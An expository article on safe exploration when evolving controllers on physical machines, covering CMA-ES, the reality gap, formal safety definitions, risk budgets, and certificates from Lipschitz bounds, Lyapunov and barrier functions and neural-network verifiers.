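# Safe exploration in evolutionary search on physical machines: testing only controllers certified as safe

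## Evolving controllers on physical machines

Evolutionary search improves a design by trying many variants, keeping the better ones and making new variants from those. Engineers use it on controllers, among other things. A controller, called a policy in robot learning, is the rule or program that uses sensor readings to set a machine's actions, such as how far a legged robot swings its knee or how much fuel a burner gets. Most of this searching happens in simulation, where a bad variant only wastes computing time. On a real robot, engine or patient, a bad variant can break the machine or injure someone, and the damage may be irreversible. Researchers call the problem of learning under this risk safe exploration. One approach is to run a variant only after a person or a program has certified it as safe.

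### Evolutionary search and CMA-ES

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a set of designs, called a population, and represents each design as a list of numbers or bits. For a controller, the numbers might be the gains of a feedback loop or the weights of a neural network. Each design gets a trial, which is one run on the machine or in a simulator. The trial gives the design a score, called its fitness, such as the distance a robot walked in ten seconds. Selection removes the low-scoring designs, and the rest become parents. In reproduction, the algorithm makes children from the parents by mutation (changing some of the numbers at random) and by recombination, or crossover (mixing the numbers of two or more parents). A child that has not yet had its trial is a candidate. One round of trials, selection and reproduction is a generation, and the algorithm repeats these rounds until it has used its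 allotted trials or the score is good enough.

Evolutionary search does not require a formula for the fitness. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the setting as black-box search, where the only information available is the scores of the points already tried. The method suits physical machines because the machine itself can be the black box. This also creates the safety problem, because the algorithm in its plain form learns how a candidate behaves by running it.

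Hansen's tutorial sets out CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, a much-used algorithm for designs with continuous parameters. (Work on it continues: *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) presents a framework for modern versions.) CMA-ES draws every candidate x from a normal distribution:

x = m + σy, where y ~ N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the distribution, roughly the current best guess. The step size σ sets the overall spread. The covariance matrix C sets the shape by determining which parameters vary a lot, which vary little and which vary together. If C is the identity matrix, the candidates form a round cloud about m; otherwise the cloud is a stretched and tilted ellipsoid.

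For a controller with ten parameters, the algorithm draws ten candidates by default (4 + 3 ln n for n parameters, rounded down). It tests all ten and ranks them by score. The new centre is a weighted average of the best five, in which the top candidate counts for about 46% and the fifth for less than 3%. To adjust the step size σ, the algorithm adds up the centre's recent moves and compares the length of the resulting path with the length expected if selection were random. It increases σ if the path is longer than expected, because the moves point the same way, and decreases σ if the path is shorter, because they cancel out. Before drawing the next ten candidates, it also stretches C along the steps that scored well and, in Hansen's default settings, shrinks it along those that scored badly.

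Learning the shape takes many generations. By Hansen's approximation, about 63% of the information in C comes from the latest n²/μ_eff generations, where μ_eff measures how evenly the weights spread over the parents. With ten parameters and the default weights, μ_eff is about 3.2, which gives about 32 generations, or 320 trials. If each candidate independently had a 1% chance of wrecking the machine, the chance of the machine surviving all 320 trials would be 0.99 to the power of 320, or about 4%.

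### Why anyone runs the trials on hardware

Most engineers would run those 320 trials in a simulator, but every simulator differs from the real environment in some ways. Together, these differences are called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys them. Most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, while real links bend and vibrate under load. They reduce contact between surfaces to points and simplified friction. They rarely model the battery, although a drop in its voltage cuts the torque that the motors can deliver, and they tend to assume that motors respond instantly. Parts also wear, and heat changes the behaviour of motors and sensors. Atmospheric turbulence and other chaotic phenomena are so sensitive to their starting conditions that even a perfect model would not reproduce a given run.

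Selection makes this worse because an evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring controllers, whether their scores come from good control or from flaws in the physics engine. A controller can score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, and then endanger the robot and the people near it. Safety equipment can also widen the gap between simulation and reality, because experimenters often put virtual walls around the real robot but leave them out of the simulation.

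Still, a faulty simulator can produce a good controller. The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected return (the average total score, with later rewards counting for less) of a policy π in each environment. The performance gap can be small even when the simulator is inaccurate, if the policy is robust to the differences between simulation and reality. Four-legged robots have learned in simulation to cross difficult terrain, and drones with simulator-trained controllers have beaten human champions at racing. But J is poorly suited to judging safety because it is an average, and the two averages can be nearly equal even if the controller crashes on rare occasions on the real machine.

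There are two common reasons to run trials on hardware. One is that a controller developed in simulation may do worse on the real machine, and its owners want to recover the lost performance. The other is that no good simulator exists. Human behaviour, for example, is poorly simulated, since simulators usually replace people with simple agents that follow preset motions. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary for this kind of reason.

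### Routes to the machine

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes several ways to get an evolved controller onto hardware. They differ greatly in how many untried controllers the machine has to run.

In a one-off transfer, evolution finishes in the simulator and the engineers load the best controller onto the robot. They usually build the real test area to resemble the sparse simulated one, and they watch the test closely. The robot runs one new controller, or a handful if the engineers correct the simulator after each test and retrain.

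In fine-tuning, the search continues on the robot after the controller is transferred from simulation. A walking controller typically loses some performance in the transfer, so the algorithm mutates it to recover the loss. Each mutant could make the robot fall, but the search at least starts from a controller that worked in simulation.

Evolution run entirely on hardware has no such start unless the engineers supply one. If the first population is random, the machine runs the worst controllers of the whole search in its first hour. Lehman suggests that safety may be harder here than in other settings, because new policies are never tested in a simulator first.

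Evolution on hardware dates back to at least 1970, when Klockgether and Schwefel published experiments on a two-phase nozzle. Allmendinger and Knowles, in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (2011), cite this work as an early case of closed-loop optimization, in which a computer plans the candidates and a physical experiment supplies the fitness. In the early 1990s Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, in Lausanne, while a group at the University of Sussex worked with a gantry robot. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) distributed the algorithm over a population of robots. They called this embodied evolution, a term that Lehman uses more loosely for any evolution conducted in the real world from the outset.

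### The capsule robots

Allmendinger and Knowles also describe a scenario involving endoscopic capsule robots, which patients swallow and which then screen, diagnose or treat them from inside the body. Developers test the capsules in animals before using them in people. In the scenario, they have 30 prototypes and can radio new control software into each one. In every generation they send out 30 candidate programs and score the results. Most bad programs only score badly, but a few make a capsule malfunction permanently, and the developers cannot replace it. After the first such loss, they can test at most 29 programs at a time. Each further loss slows the search again, and the search ends when no working capsules are left.

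The capsules are hypothetical. Real experiments cost too much to repeat often enough for statistics, so Allmendinger and Knowles used artificial fitness landscapes, in which a formula assigns a score to every string of 50 bits. They drew 1,000 random strings, started from the best 30 and treated any string that scored below the 250th best as lethal. Each lethal string tested shrank the population by one. On rugged landscapes where a few bits mattered much more than the rest, a conventional genetic algorithm (an evolutionary algorithm that works on such strings) had no population left after an average of about 25 of the planned 200 generations.

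As a simplification, this model equates danger with low fitness, so a search that stays among good designs also stays fairly safe. This may not carry over to a real robot, where the fastest gait may be the one closest to a fall.

### Safe parents, unsafe children

Every founder in those experiments was safe, and the algorithm never bred from a lethal string. Each lethal string therefore had safe parents.

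Mutation size is part of the explanation. The usual method flips each bit with a small probability, so it occasionally flips many at once and produces a child far from its parents, where their survival is little evidence that the child will survive. Allmendinger and Knowles generally got better results by flipping exactly one bit and avoiding crossover. Diversity also hurt performance when some strings were lethal. On one rugged landscape, a set of independent hill-climbers, each improving its own string, reached an average best fitness of about 0.74 without lethal strings, ahead of the other methods. With lethal strings, this fell to 0.67, close to the 0.63 of pure random sampling. An algorithm that bred only from the single best string dropped just from 0.72 to 0.71.

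Small changes can also be lethal, because on a rugged landscape a lethal string may be right next to an excellent one. On a physical machine, a slight increase in a feedback gain can make a joint oscillate, turning a safe controller into an unsafe one. Lehman observes that in some robotics tasks most mutations of a working controller produce degenerate and possibly damaging behaviour.

CMA-ES has no special protection against sampling unsafe controllers. When C is the identity matrix, a typical candidate lies about σ√n from the centre, so with 100 parameters it is about ten step sizes away even though each parameter has moved by only about one. The normal distribution is also unbounded, so a candidate can land at any distance from the centre. Averaging safe parents can produce an unsafe controller too. If one controller steers a robot to the left of a post and another steers it to the right,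 their average may drive the robot into the post.

It is hard to say how often evolved controllers damage real robots, because experimenters design their set-ups to avoid danger or add safeguards to each robot individually, and Lehman doubts that anyone would consider a broken robot worth publishing.

A fitness penalty for breaking something comes too late to prevent the first breakage. Lehman gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, which has to break a vase before the penalty can affect the search. Likewise, the penalty for losing a capsule is applied only once the capsule is lost. A bigger penalty does not help in Hansen's CMA-ES, which uses only the ranking of the scores. Once a candidate is last, lowering its score further changes nothing, so a wrecked machine leads to the same update as a harmless trial that finished last. Penalties for near misses can work better where the danger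 gives a measurable warning, as when a motor heats up before it burns out, but a capsule that simply stops responding gives no such warning.

### Safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues list safe exploration as one of five practical problems in preventing accidents with machine learning. The problem is to ensure that exploratory actions do not have harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. They group it with problems in which the designers have specified the right objective but the learning process causes harm. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The capsules fit this description because the developers can lose hardware even if the fitness function is flawless.

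In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and simple methods explore by occasionally choosing an action at random. Amodei and colleagues, who wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, warn that a strategy that explores coherently over a longer period could do more harm than random actions. Evolutionary search explores this way, since a mutated controller runs the machine for the whole trial.

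Under their definition, enough learning can also justify some harm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) sets a stricter aim, that the agent should respect its safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. The stricter version is the natural one for an irreplaceable machine or a patient.

Testing only controllers certified as safe can, if taken literally, stop the search altogether. Allmendinger and Knowles argue that if any untried design might be lethal, a rule that admits only safe designs permits no innovation, so they accepted some losses. The alternative is to assume some connection between untried designs and what the engineers already know. Allmendinger and Knowles mention one such assumption as future work, that similar designs tend to have similar fitness. A program could then screen the candidates and not upload those likely to be lethal. Lehman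 writes that learning which actions are unsafe would require an accurate model of the world that identifies catastrophes, labelled data on every possible cause of danger, or live experience under an overseer who steps in before harm occurs. He doubts that any of these is available without extensive knowledge of the domain or direct human intervention.

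## What counts as an unsafe trial and what a certificate must assume

A program can check candidates for safety only if someone has defined an unsafe trial. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) gives a formal definition for evolutionary search.

### The formal definition

They define a safe optimization problem as a search for the highest score under a constraint whose violation causes an irrevocable loss. Each trial of a candidate x gives a reading

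y(x) = f(x) + ε

Here f is the objective function, which the search can learn about only through trials, and ε is random noise. The trial is safe if y(x) is at least h, the known safety threshold, and unsafe otherwise. The search usually starts from safe seeds, candidates already known to be safe. It also has a safety budget, the number of unsafe trials it may make, which is often zero and otherwise small. The run ends when it has used up its trials or its safety budget. Kim and colleagues give the example of experiments on rats with spinal cord injuries, in which researchers looked for the electrical stimulation that best activated the leg muscles. A bad setting would harm the rat's rehabilitation, so the budget was zero.

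This version uses one quantity as both the score and the measure of safety, as Allmendinger and Knowles did with their lethal strings. An earlier survey, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, separates the two:

maximize f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and sⱼ(x) ≥ hⱼ

For a drone, f might be its speed around a course. The safety function s₁ might be its smallest distance from a wall, and s₂ the margin left before a motor overheats.

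The functions gᵢ express ordinary feasibility constraints, such as the range of settings that an instrument accepts. The search may violate these constraints any number of times without serious consequence. Neither feasibility nor safety implies the other.

Noise complicates the 2022 definition because the threshold applies to the measured value. If a candidate's true value is one standard deviation above h, about 16% of its trials still count as unsafe. That count is right if the noise comes from gusts of wind that push the drone towards the wall, but too high if only the distance sensor is noisy.

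Some trials give no reading. A dead capsule sends no data, so its developers learn that it violated the constraint but not by how much. The survey handles this case by replacing the reading of every unsafe trial with −1, so a search cannot distinguish a candidate that just missed the threshold from one that was far from it.

### Penalties and average costs

Many robot-learning methods handle failures more loosely. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes crash constraints, which apply when an experimenter has to stop a trial early and gets no useful score. (Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one.) A simple remedy is to give every crashed trial the same penalty, but no penalty can prevent the first crash.

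*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint in reinforcement learning. One of the most popular requires the expected total cost of a trial not to exceed a limit. If a fall costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, a controller that falls in one trial out of ten is acceptable. This form is popular partly because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in a weighted sum.

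*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If the limit applies only to average consumption, the car can still run out of charge on some trips. Stricter formulations limit the probability that a trial ever enters an unsafe state, or require the constraint to hold with probability one at every step.

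Averaging over time can also hide failures. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) considers the probability of being in a safe state, averaged over the steps of a trial. A safe trial requires a high average, but a high average doesn't guarantee a safe trial. A controller that is in an unsafe state for one step of every 1,000-step trial is safe 99.9% of the time, yet none of its trials is safe.

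It also matters when the guarantee applies. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety once learning has converged from those that also guarantee it during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the stricter requirement that constraints hold with probability one even during training.

### Hard cases

Engineers cannot classify a legged robot's fall as safe or unsafe from its motion alone. If the fall bends a bracket that a technician can straighten in ten minutes, the loss is not irrevocable, so the trial was not unsafe by the formal definition. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) deals with failures of this kind, which are unwelcome but not catastrophic, and treats them as a source of information. If the bracket breaks and the laboratory has only five spares, the same fall uses up one of the five failures in the budget. If someone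 may be standing next to the robot, the budget should be zero.

Wear is harder to fit into the definition. A hard landing may wear a gearbox slightly without breaking it, but whether a controller meets the constraint s(x) ≥ h does not depend on how many trials came before. Wachi and colleagues describe a technique for limiting a quantity that adds up within a trial, which is to track the remaining allowance and require each addition to fit within it. Engineers could carry the allowance over from trial to trial. If a gearbox can take 100 hard landings and a controller makes three per trial, one landing is left after 33 trials, and the 34th trial of the same controller is unsafe. The sum must count late landings in full, whereas many reinforcement-learning formulas give later terms less weight. The method also requires knowing how many hard landings the gearbox can take.

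A controller that is safe on a dry floor may slip on a wet one, so a certificate must state the conditions it covers. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026), an evolution strategy from the same family as CMA-ES searches for small neural-network controllers. A statistical test then verifies the controller it finds for a stated distribution of scenarios, with a stated confidence and error. If that distribution contains no wet floors, the result does not cover them. *SafeAdapt* (2026) defines safety by states instead of trials, and counts a policy as safe if it chooses a safe action in every state where some action is unsafe. Under this definition, a controller that would react dangerously to a wet floor is unsafe even if the floor stays dry, provided the engineers included wet floors among the states.

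A trial can also leave the machine in danger without damaging it. A drone might finish under a low beam with an almost empty battery. The next candidate may be safe from the usual starting point, but nobody has checked it from this state. The formal definition works if someone returns the machine to the same starting state after each trial. Otherwise the engineers also need the condition that Kim and colleagues call returnability in their survey. It requires that a sequence of safe steps lead from wherever the machine ends up back to a known safe state. A trial that ends without such a way back should count as unsafe.

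### Risk per trial and risk per run

Many certificates allow a small probability of failure, and a small risk per trial can become a large one over a whole search. If each of 1,000 independent trials has a 0.1% risk of failure, the chance that none fails is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If the search has a safety budget of three failures, the chance of exceeding it is only about 2%.

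To keep the risk of the whole run below 5%, engineers can divide the 5% among the trials. With 1,000 trials, each may have a risk of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (Boole's inequality). This holds even if the trials are not independent.

The same division works inside a single trial. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a limit δ on the probability that a trial ever becomes unsafe equally among the trial's T + 1 time steps, so each step gets δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, which is enough to enforce the limit. It also excludes some acceptable controllers, because if a controller rarely fails but then spends 50 steps in an unsafe state, that one failure is counted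 50 times.

Independence is often a poor assumption, because many certificates in a search may depend on the same premise. Suppose 1,000 candidates are all safe if a model of the machine is correct, and the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance of any unsafe trial in the run is then at most 0.1%, far below the 63% calculated under independence. But if the model is wrong, many trials may fail in succession and use up even a large safety budget.

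The probability that a trial is unsafe can be much higher than the filter's false acceptance rate, which is the share of unsafe mutants it accepts. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 mutants are unsafe, and the filter accepts 1% of the unsafe ones and half of the safe ones. Then 9 unsafe and 50 safe mutants reach the machine, so about 15% of the trials (9 of 59) are unsafe.

### Can a safe search find anything new?

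Allmendinger and Knowles argued that a search limited to safe designs permits no innovation if any unseen design could be lethal. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

- The search tests a design only if the engineers already know that it is safe.
- The engineers can find out whether a design is safe only by testing it.
- To find something new, the search has to test a design that nobody has tested.

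Together these premises imply that the search can only repeat old trials, so anyone who wants a safe search to make progress has to reject one of them. The premise that novelty requires an untested design is hard to reject, because even a new controller found in a simulator still has to run on the machine for the first time.

Allmendinger and Knowles dropped the requirement of prior knowledge and accepted the loss of some capsules. A milder change, requiring only that a design is probably safe, does not help by itself. The engineers still need grounds for that probability, and they have none before the test if only testing the design itself is informative.

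Certificates assume that engineers can show a design is safe without testing it. The original argument relies on the claim that an untested design could be lethal. That is always conceivable, but conceivability alone is too weak a reason to stop the search. The argument works only if the engineers know nothing that counts against the possibility, and often they do know something.

They may know that small changes in a controller have limited effects. If the safety function s changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant, then a tested controller x₀ gives a bound for every other controller x:

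s(x) ≥ s(x₀) − L · d(x, x₀)

Here d is the distance between the two sets of parameters. Suppose a drone stayed at least 50 cm from the wall in its first trial, the threshold is 20 cm and L is 10 cm per unit. Every controller within three units of the first is then safe. If the search tests one at that distance and measures a clearance of 45 cm, it can certify every controller within 2.5 units of the new one, including some that were out of reach before. The search makes progress without ever running an uncertified candidate. (With noisy readings, it would have to use a cautious lower estimate of the clearance.)

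Engineers who know the drone's equations of motion can also use a model to calculate its clearance before the first flight, then subtract an allowance for the model's errors. Data from earlier trials can help too, if there is a rule for inferring a new design's safety from the results of old ones. Kim and colleagues describe a 2009 method called violation avoidance, which rejects a candidate if the closest design already tested was unsafe. The rule sets no limit on distance, so it can accept a candidate far from any tested design.

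Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Trials alone cannot prove that L is large enough, because the safety function could still drop sharply between two tested controllers, however many the engineers test. Kim and colleagues say that knowing L is a strong assumption in practice. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) presents an evolutionary algorithm that starts from safe seeds and estimates L from candidates evaluated in its last five iterations. Its certificates therefore depend on the accuracy of that estimate, and the algorithm also assumes that safety readings are noiseless.

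The objection of Allmendinger and Knowles thus still applies in a new form, since any untested region could be steeper than L allows. The engineers are still better off, because they can use their knowledge of the machine's mechanics to argue about one number, L, which is easier than judging thousands of controllers one at a time.

### Sources of knowledge about danger

Lehman's tentative list of sources (an accurate model, labelled data or an overseer) concerns what it takes to learn which things are unsafe. A certificate requires less, because engineers can know that every controller within three units of a safe seed is safe without knowing anything about the controllers further out. Safe seeds combined with a smoothness limit are therefore a source that the list leaves out, unless one stretches "accurate model" to include a single upper limit.

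If the safety budget is above zero, the search can learn from its failures without an overseer, as capsule developers do when they lose a capsule. Physical limits can also make detailed knowledge of the hazards unnecessary. If a robot arm's motors are too weak to injure anyone, nobody has to list the ways it might hit a person.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) describes agents that explore a simple simulated environment with hazardous zones. A slowly changing network, called the instinct, adjusts the noisy actions of the network that is learning the task. Over 20 repetitions, agents with the instinct averaged 0.05 hazard violations, against 75.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the experimenters removed the instinct after training, the average rose to 8.6. This example fits Lehman's list because most of the knowledge came from a simulator and a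 signal that marked the hazards. It may look like another exception because the agents seem to need no overseer while they learn a new task, but they acquired the instinct in earlier training, where a simulated hazard could not damage anything.

The list is incomplete, but Lehman's broader conclusion, that safe exploration takes either extensive domain knowledge or human intervention, holds up better. Even with a smoothness assumption, someone has to choose the safe seeds, set the threshold and justify L, but this can require much less knowledge than a full account of every possible accident.

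### "Safe mutations"

Some evolutionary methods have "safe" in their names but only make harmful candidates less likely. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, call a mutation safe if the child network responds to inputs much as its parent did. They wanted to evolve large networks, in which random changes to thousands of weights usually destroy whatever the network could do.

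Their program records a sample of I inputs during the parent's trial. For a proposed change δ to the weights w, it then calculates the average squared change in the network's outputs:

Divergence = (1/I) Σᵢ Σₖ [NN(Xᵢ; w)ₖ − NN(Xᵢ; w + δ)ₖ]²

Here Xᵢ is a recorded input and k runs over the outputs. Calculating the divergence takes some computing but no further trials. In one version, the program picks a random direction for the mutation and adjusts its length until the divergence reaches a chosen value. The more effective version uses gradients to measure how strongly each weight affects the outputs. It then divides each weight's random change by that sensitivity, so weights with a large influence change only a little.

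Lehman and colleagues tested these mutations on a memory task with strings of bits and on simulated mazes. On the memory task, ordinary mutation failed in three of 20 runs, and gradient-based mutations found solutions significantly faster. When the experimenters mutated the finished networks again, gradient-based mutations preserved more of the networks' performance. In one maze, the method evolved networks with up to a million weights or about a hundred layers. The experiments involved no hardware that could be damaged, and they did not count unsafe trials.

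A limit on divergence is not a certificate, because it includes no safety threshold and ignores how close the parent was to an accident. A child may differ only slightly from a parent that was about to fall. The recorded inputs also cover only situations that the parent met, and small changes can add up to a large one over many generations. Lehman later suggested adapting such mutations to safe exploration, on the assumption that larger changes in a policy are more likely to ruin it. This would lower the risk per trial, but by an unknown amount.

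*Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) introduces Safety-Oriented Search, which runs alongside an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The method stores the unsafe states that the agent visits and periodically makes mutated copies of the agent. It sizes the random changes as Lehman and colleagues do, but measures each weight's sensitivity on a batch of the stored unsafe states. These states affect only the size of the changes. Their direction is still random, so selection has to pick out the mutants that behave more safely.

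To select the next agent, the program first runs all the mutants and keeps those that earn at least as much reward as the current agent with no higher cost. It then checks these against three handwritten rules, one of which requires a robot to turn or back away when a hazard is close in front. The mutant that breaks the rules least often replaces the agent, unless the original agent does better. Formally checking the networks would take too long during training, so the program estimates the violations from samples, which cuts the computing time by a factor of more than 73. With 60 samples, the estimate was within 0.5% of the formal result.

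Marchesini and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where robots pursue goals among hazards, with ten runs per task. They combined it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The combination earned about as much reward as PPO alone, with much less unsafe behaviour. Its level of unsafe behaviour was close to that of a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for such behaviour, though that version often learned to stand still or drive in circles. On one task, they also tried replacing the new mutations with plain random noise, and then with mutations based on arbitrary states. Both versions earned less reward than PPO alone and behaved less safely, which suggests that the stored unsafe states were essential to the gain. *Safety-informed mutations for evolutionary deep reinforcement learning* (2022) reports improved safety at a comparable reward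 on a locomotion benchmark with 12 degrees of freedom and on a navigation task.

As published, the method would not protect a physical machine. The program can store unsafe states only after the agent has entered them, and it checks each mutant against the rules only after the mutant has run. Marchesini and colleagues assume a simulator, where this order is harmless. On hardware, the check would have to come before the trial, and passing it would mean only that the mutant had satisfied three handwritten rules on a sample of inputs.

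## Certificates proved from a model of the machine

Engineers who have equations for how a machine moves can check a candidate controller before its trial. They insert its control rule into the equations and prove that the combined system stays out of danger. The proof can cover every state in a chosen region instead of a sample. The equations never match the machine exactly, so engineers replace each uncertain quantity with a range, such as a payload between 1 and 2 kg, and require the proof to hold for every value in it. The model need not be accurate as long as the ranges contain the true values.

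### A worked example

Suppose x is a drone's sideways distance from its flight path, and the drone moves according to

x′ = 1.2x + bu, with u = −kx

Here x′ is the distance one control step later and u is the controller's correction. Without correction, the distance grows by 20% per step. The gain k sets how strongly the controller corrects and is the only number the search can change. The engineers know only that the motor strength b lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

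Substituting the control rule gives x′ = (1.2 − bk)x. If the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, every step shrinks the distance and the drone returns to its path. This requires bk to be between 0.2 and 2.2. The weakest motors set the lower limit on the gain, k > 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the strongest set the upper limit, k < 2.2/1.5 ≈ 1.467. The proof therefore certifies every gain between 0.4 and 1.467. It also holds if b changes during the flight, as it might when the battery runs down, because each step shrinks the distance for any b between 0.5 and 1.5.

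A filter based on this proof rejects some safe gains. If b is actually 0.5, the best gain is 2.4, which brings the drone back to its path in one step. The filter rejects this gain because it would be unstable if b were 1.5.

The filter can also accept an unsafe gain. If b is really 1.7, a gain of 1.4 multiplies the distance by −1.18 at every step. The drone swings from side to side, and an initial error of 10 cm exceeds 1 m at the 14th step. The proof is correct, but it covers only drones with b between 0.5 and 1.5. Any certificate proved from a model applies to the machine only as far as the model describes it accurately.

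Engineers can guard against this error by widening the range, but then fewer gains pass. Raising the upper end of the range to 1.7 lowers the limit on the gain to 1.294, which excludes 1.4. If the range runs from 0.1 to 1.5, k must be above 2 and below 1.467, so no gain passes, even though each value of b in that range has gains that work for it. Narrowing the range lets more gains pass. If measurements show that b is at most 0.8, the limit rises to 2.75 and the filter accepts 2.4.

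### Stability and staying within limits

For a machine with several state variables, such as positions and velocities, engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function. It assigns a number V(x) to every state x, much as physics assigns an energy. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, list the conditions for a machine whose target state is x = 0:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region
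- V decreases along every trajectory

If the machine moves in continuous time with velocity f(x), the last condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0, where ∇V is the gradient of V. Checking this doesn't require solving the equations of motion, because the condition involves only the direction the machine is moving at each state. In the drone example, V(x) = x² works for every certified gain.

A Lyapunov function V guarantees that the machine settles at its target if it starts close enough. To find which states are close enough, engineers look for a level c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside the region where V decreases. A machine that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. Proving that V decreases throughout a box is not enough by itself, because a machine that starts near a corner can leave the box while V is still falling.

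A stable machine can still break its limits on the way to the target. Suppose a vehicle has position x and velocity v, where x′ = 0.5x + 2v and v′ = 0.5v. If both start at 1, its position goes to 2.5, then 2.25, then 1.625, and eventually approaches 0. The system is stable, but if there is a wall at 2, the vehicle hits it on the first step.

To prove that a machine stays within its limits, engineers use a barrier function h. It must be negative at every unsafe state, and if h(x) ≥ 0 at one step, then h(x′) ≥ 0 at the next, for every allowed value of the uncertain quantities. A machine that starts with h(x) ≥ 0 then never reaches an unsafe state, though it may wander about inside the limits forever without settling. (Barrier functions are also the basis of many runtime overrides.)

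If wind is added to the drone example, a stable controller can still hit a wall. Suppose gusts push the drone by up to 0.3 m per step and walls stand 1 m to either side of the path. With h(x) = 1 − |x|, the barrier condition requires the correction factor to be at most 0.7 in size, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 = 1. Only gains between 1 and about 1.267 meet this condition. A gain of 1.4 is stable for every b in the range, but with b = 1.5 the correction and a gust can together carry the drone from 1 m on one side of the path to 1.2 m on the other.

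In a third kind of proof, engineers start with the set of possible initial states and calculate a set that contains every state the machine could reach one step later. They then repeat the calculation from that set. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the trial is safe for as many steps as they calculated. With a gain of 1.4 and a start within 0.5 m of the path, the drone is within 0.75 m of the path after one step, 0.975 m after two and about 1.18 m after three. Engineers can therefore certify this gain for a trial of two steps, although no barrier function could certify it for an unlimited trial.

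For most machines the exact reachable set has a complicated shape, so engineers enclose it in a simpler one, such as a box. This over-approximation keeps the proof valid because if the box avoids the walls, so does everything inside it. But the box includes states that the machine cannot reach, and the next step of the calculation starts from the whole box. The excess can build up until the box touches a wall and the engineers have to reject a safe controller.

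*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) was an early use of Lyapunov functions in safe reinforcement learning. Its agents learn to control a system by switching among controllers that engineers designed beforehand. Switching between two stable controllers can make the system unstable, but if both make the same function V decrease, then V decreases in whatever order the agent uses them. Perkins and Barto designed their controllers so that any switching policy is safe, including exploratory switching during learning, and demonstrated the approach on four simulated control problems. Engineers could do the safety analysis once, before learning began, because the agent could choose only among the supplied controllers. An evolutionary search that is free to propose any controller needs a new proof for each candidate.

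### Verifying neural-network controllers

A proof by hand is rarely practical if the candidate is a neural network, so engineers use a verifier, a program that tries either to prove a property for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. In a filter, an unsound verifier can cause false acceptances, and an incomplete one causes false rejections.

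Many verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer. For example, a small network might have an input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons that both output x, and an output neuron that subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. A simple verifier uses only the range of each hidden neuron, 0 to 1, so it calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1 and cannot prove that it stays below 0.6. If the verifier splits the input range in half and repeats the calculation, each half gives an output between −0.5 and 0.5, which completes the proof. This procedure is called branch and bound. Better verifiers track the relations between neurons, so they need fewer splits.

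Splitting takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two variables and ten billion for ten. *Hyperlyve* therefore uses another property of networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Within any region where the same neurons are active, the network's slope is constant. Yarbrough and colleagues train a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function V, and their program (also named Hyperlyve) lists all of these regions. The lowest value of V in a region lies at one of its corners, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. Since the slope of V is constant in each region, the only complicated part left in the decrease condition is the machine's equation of motion, which the program handles by branch and bound. Wherever a condition fails, the program adds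 the counterexample to the training data and retrains V.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete if it has unlimited time, and that the general problem is co-NP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. In practice every verifier has a time limit, so even a complete one will leave some candidates undecided.

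If the verifier can neither prove a candidate safe nor find a counterexample, the candidate has to count as rejected. Failing to find a counterexample is only the kind of evidence that sampling provides. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that sampling gives no formal guarantee, although several earlier studies validated their controllers that way. Accepting undecided candidates could also make the population drift towards controllers that nobody can verify, because controllers too complicated to check would pass the filter while simpler ones with a detectable fault would not.

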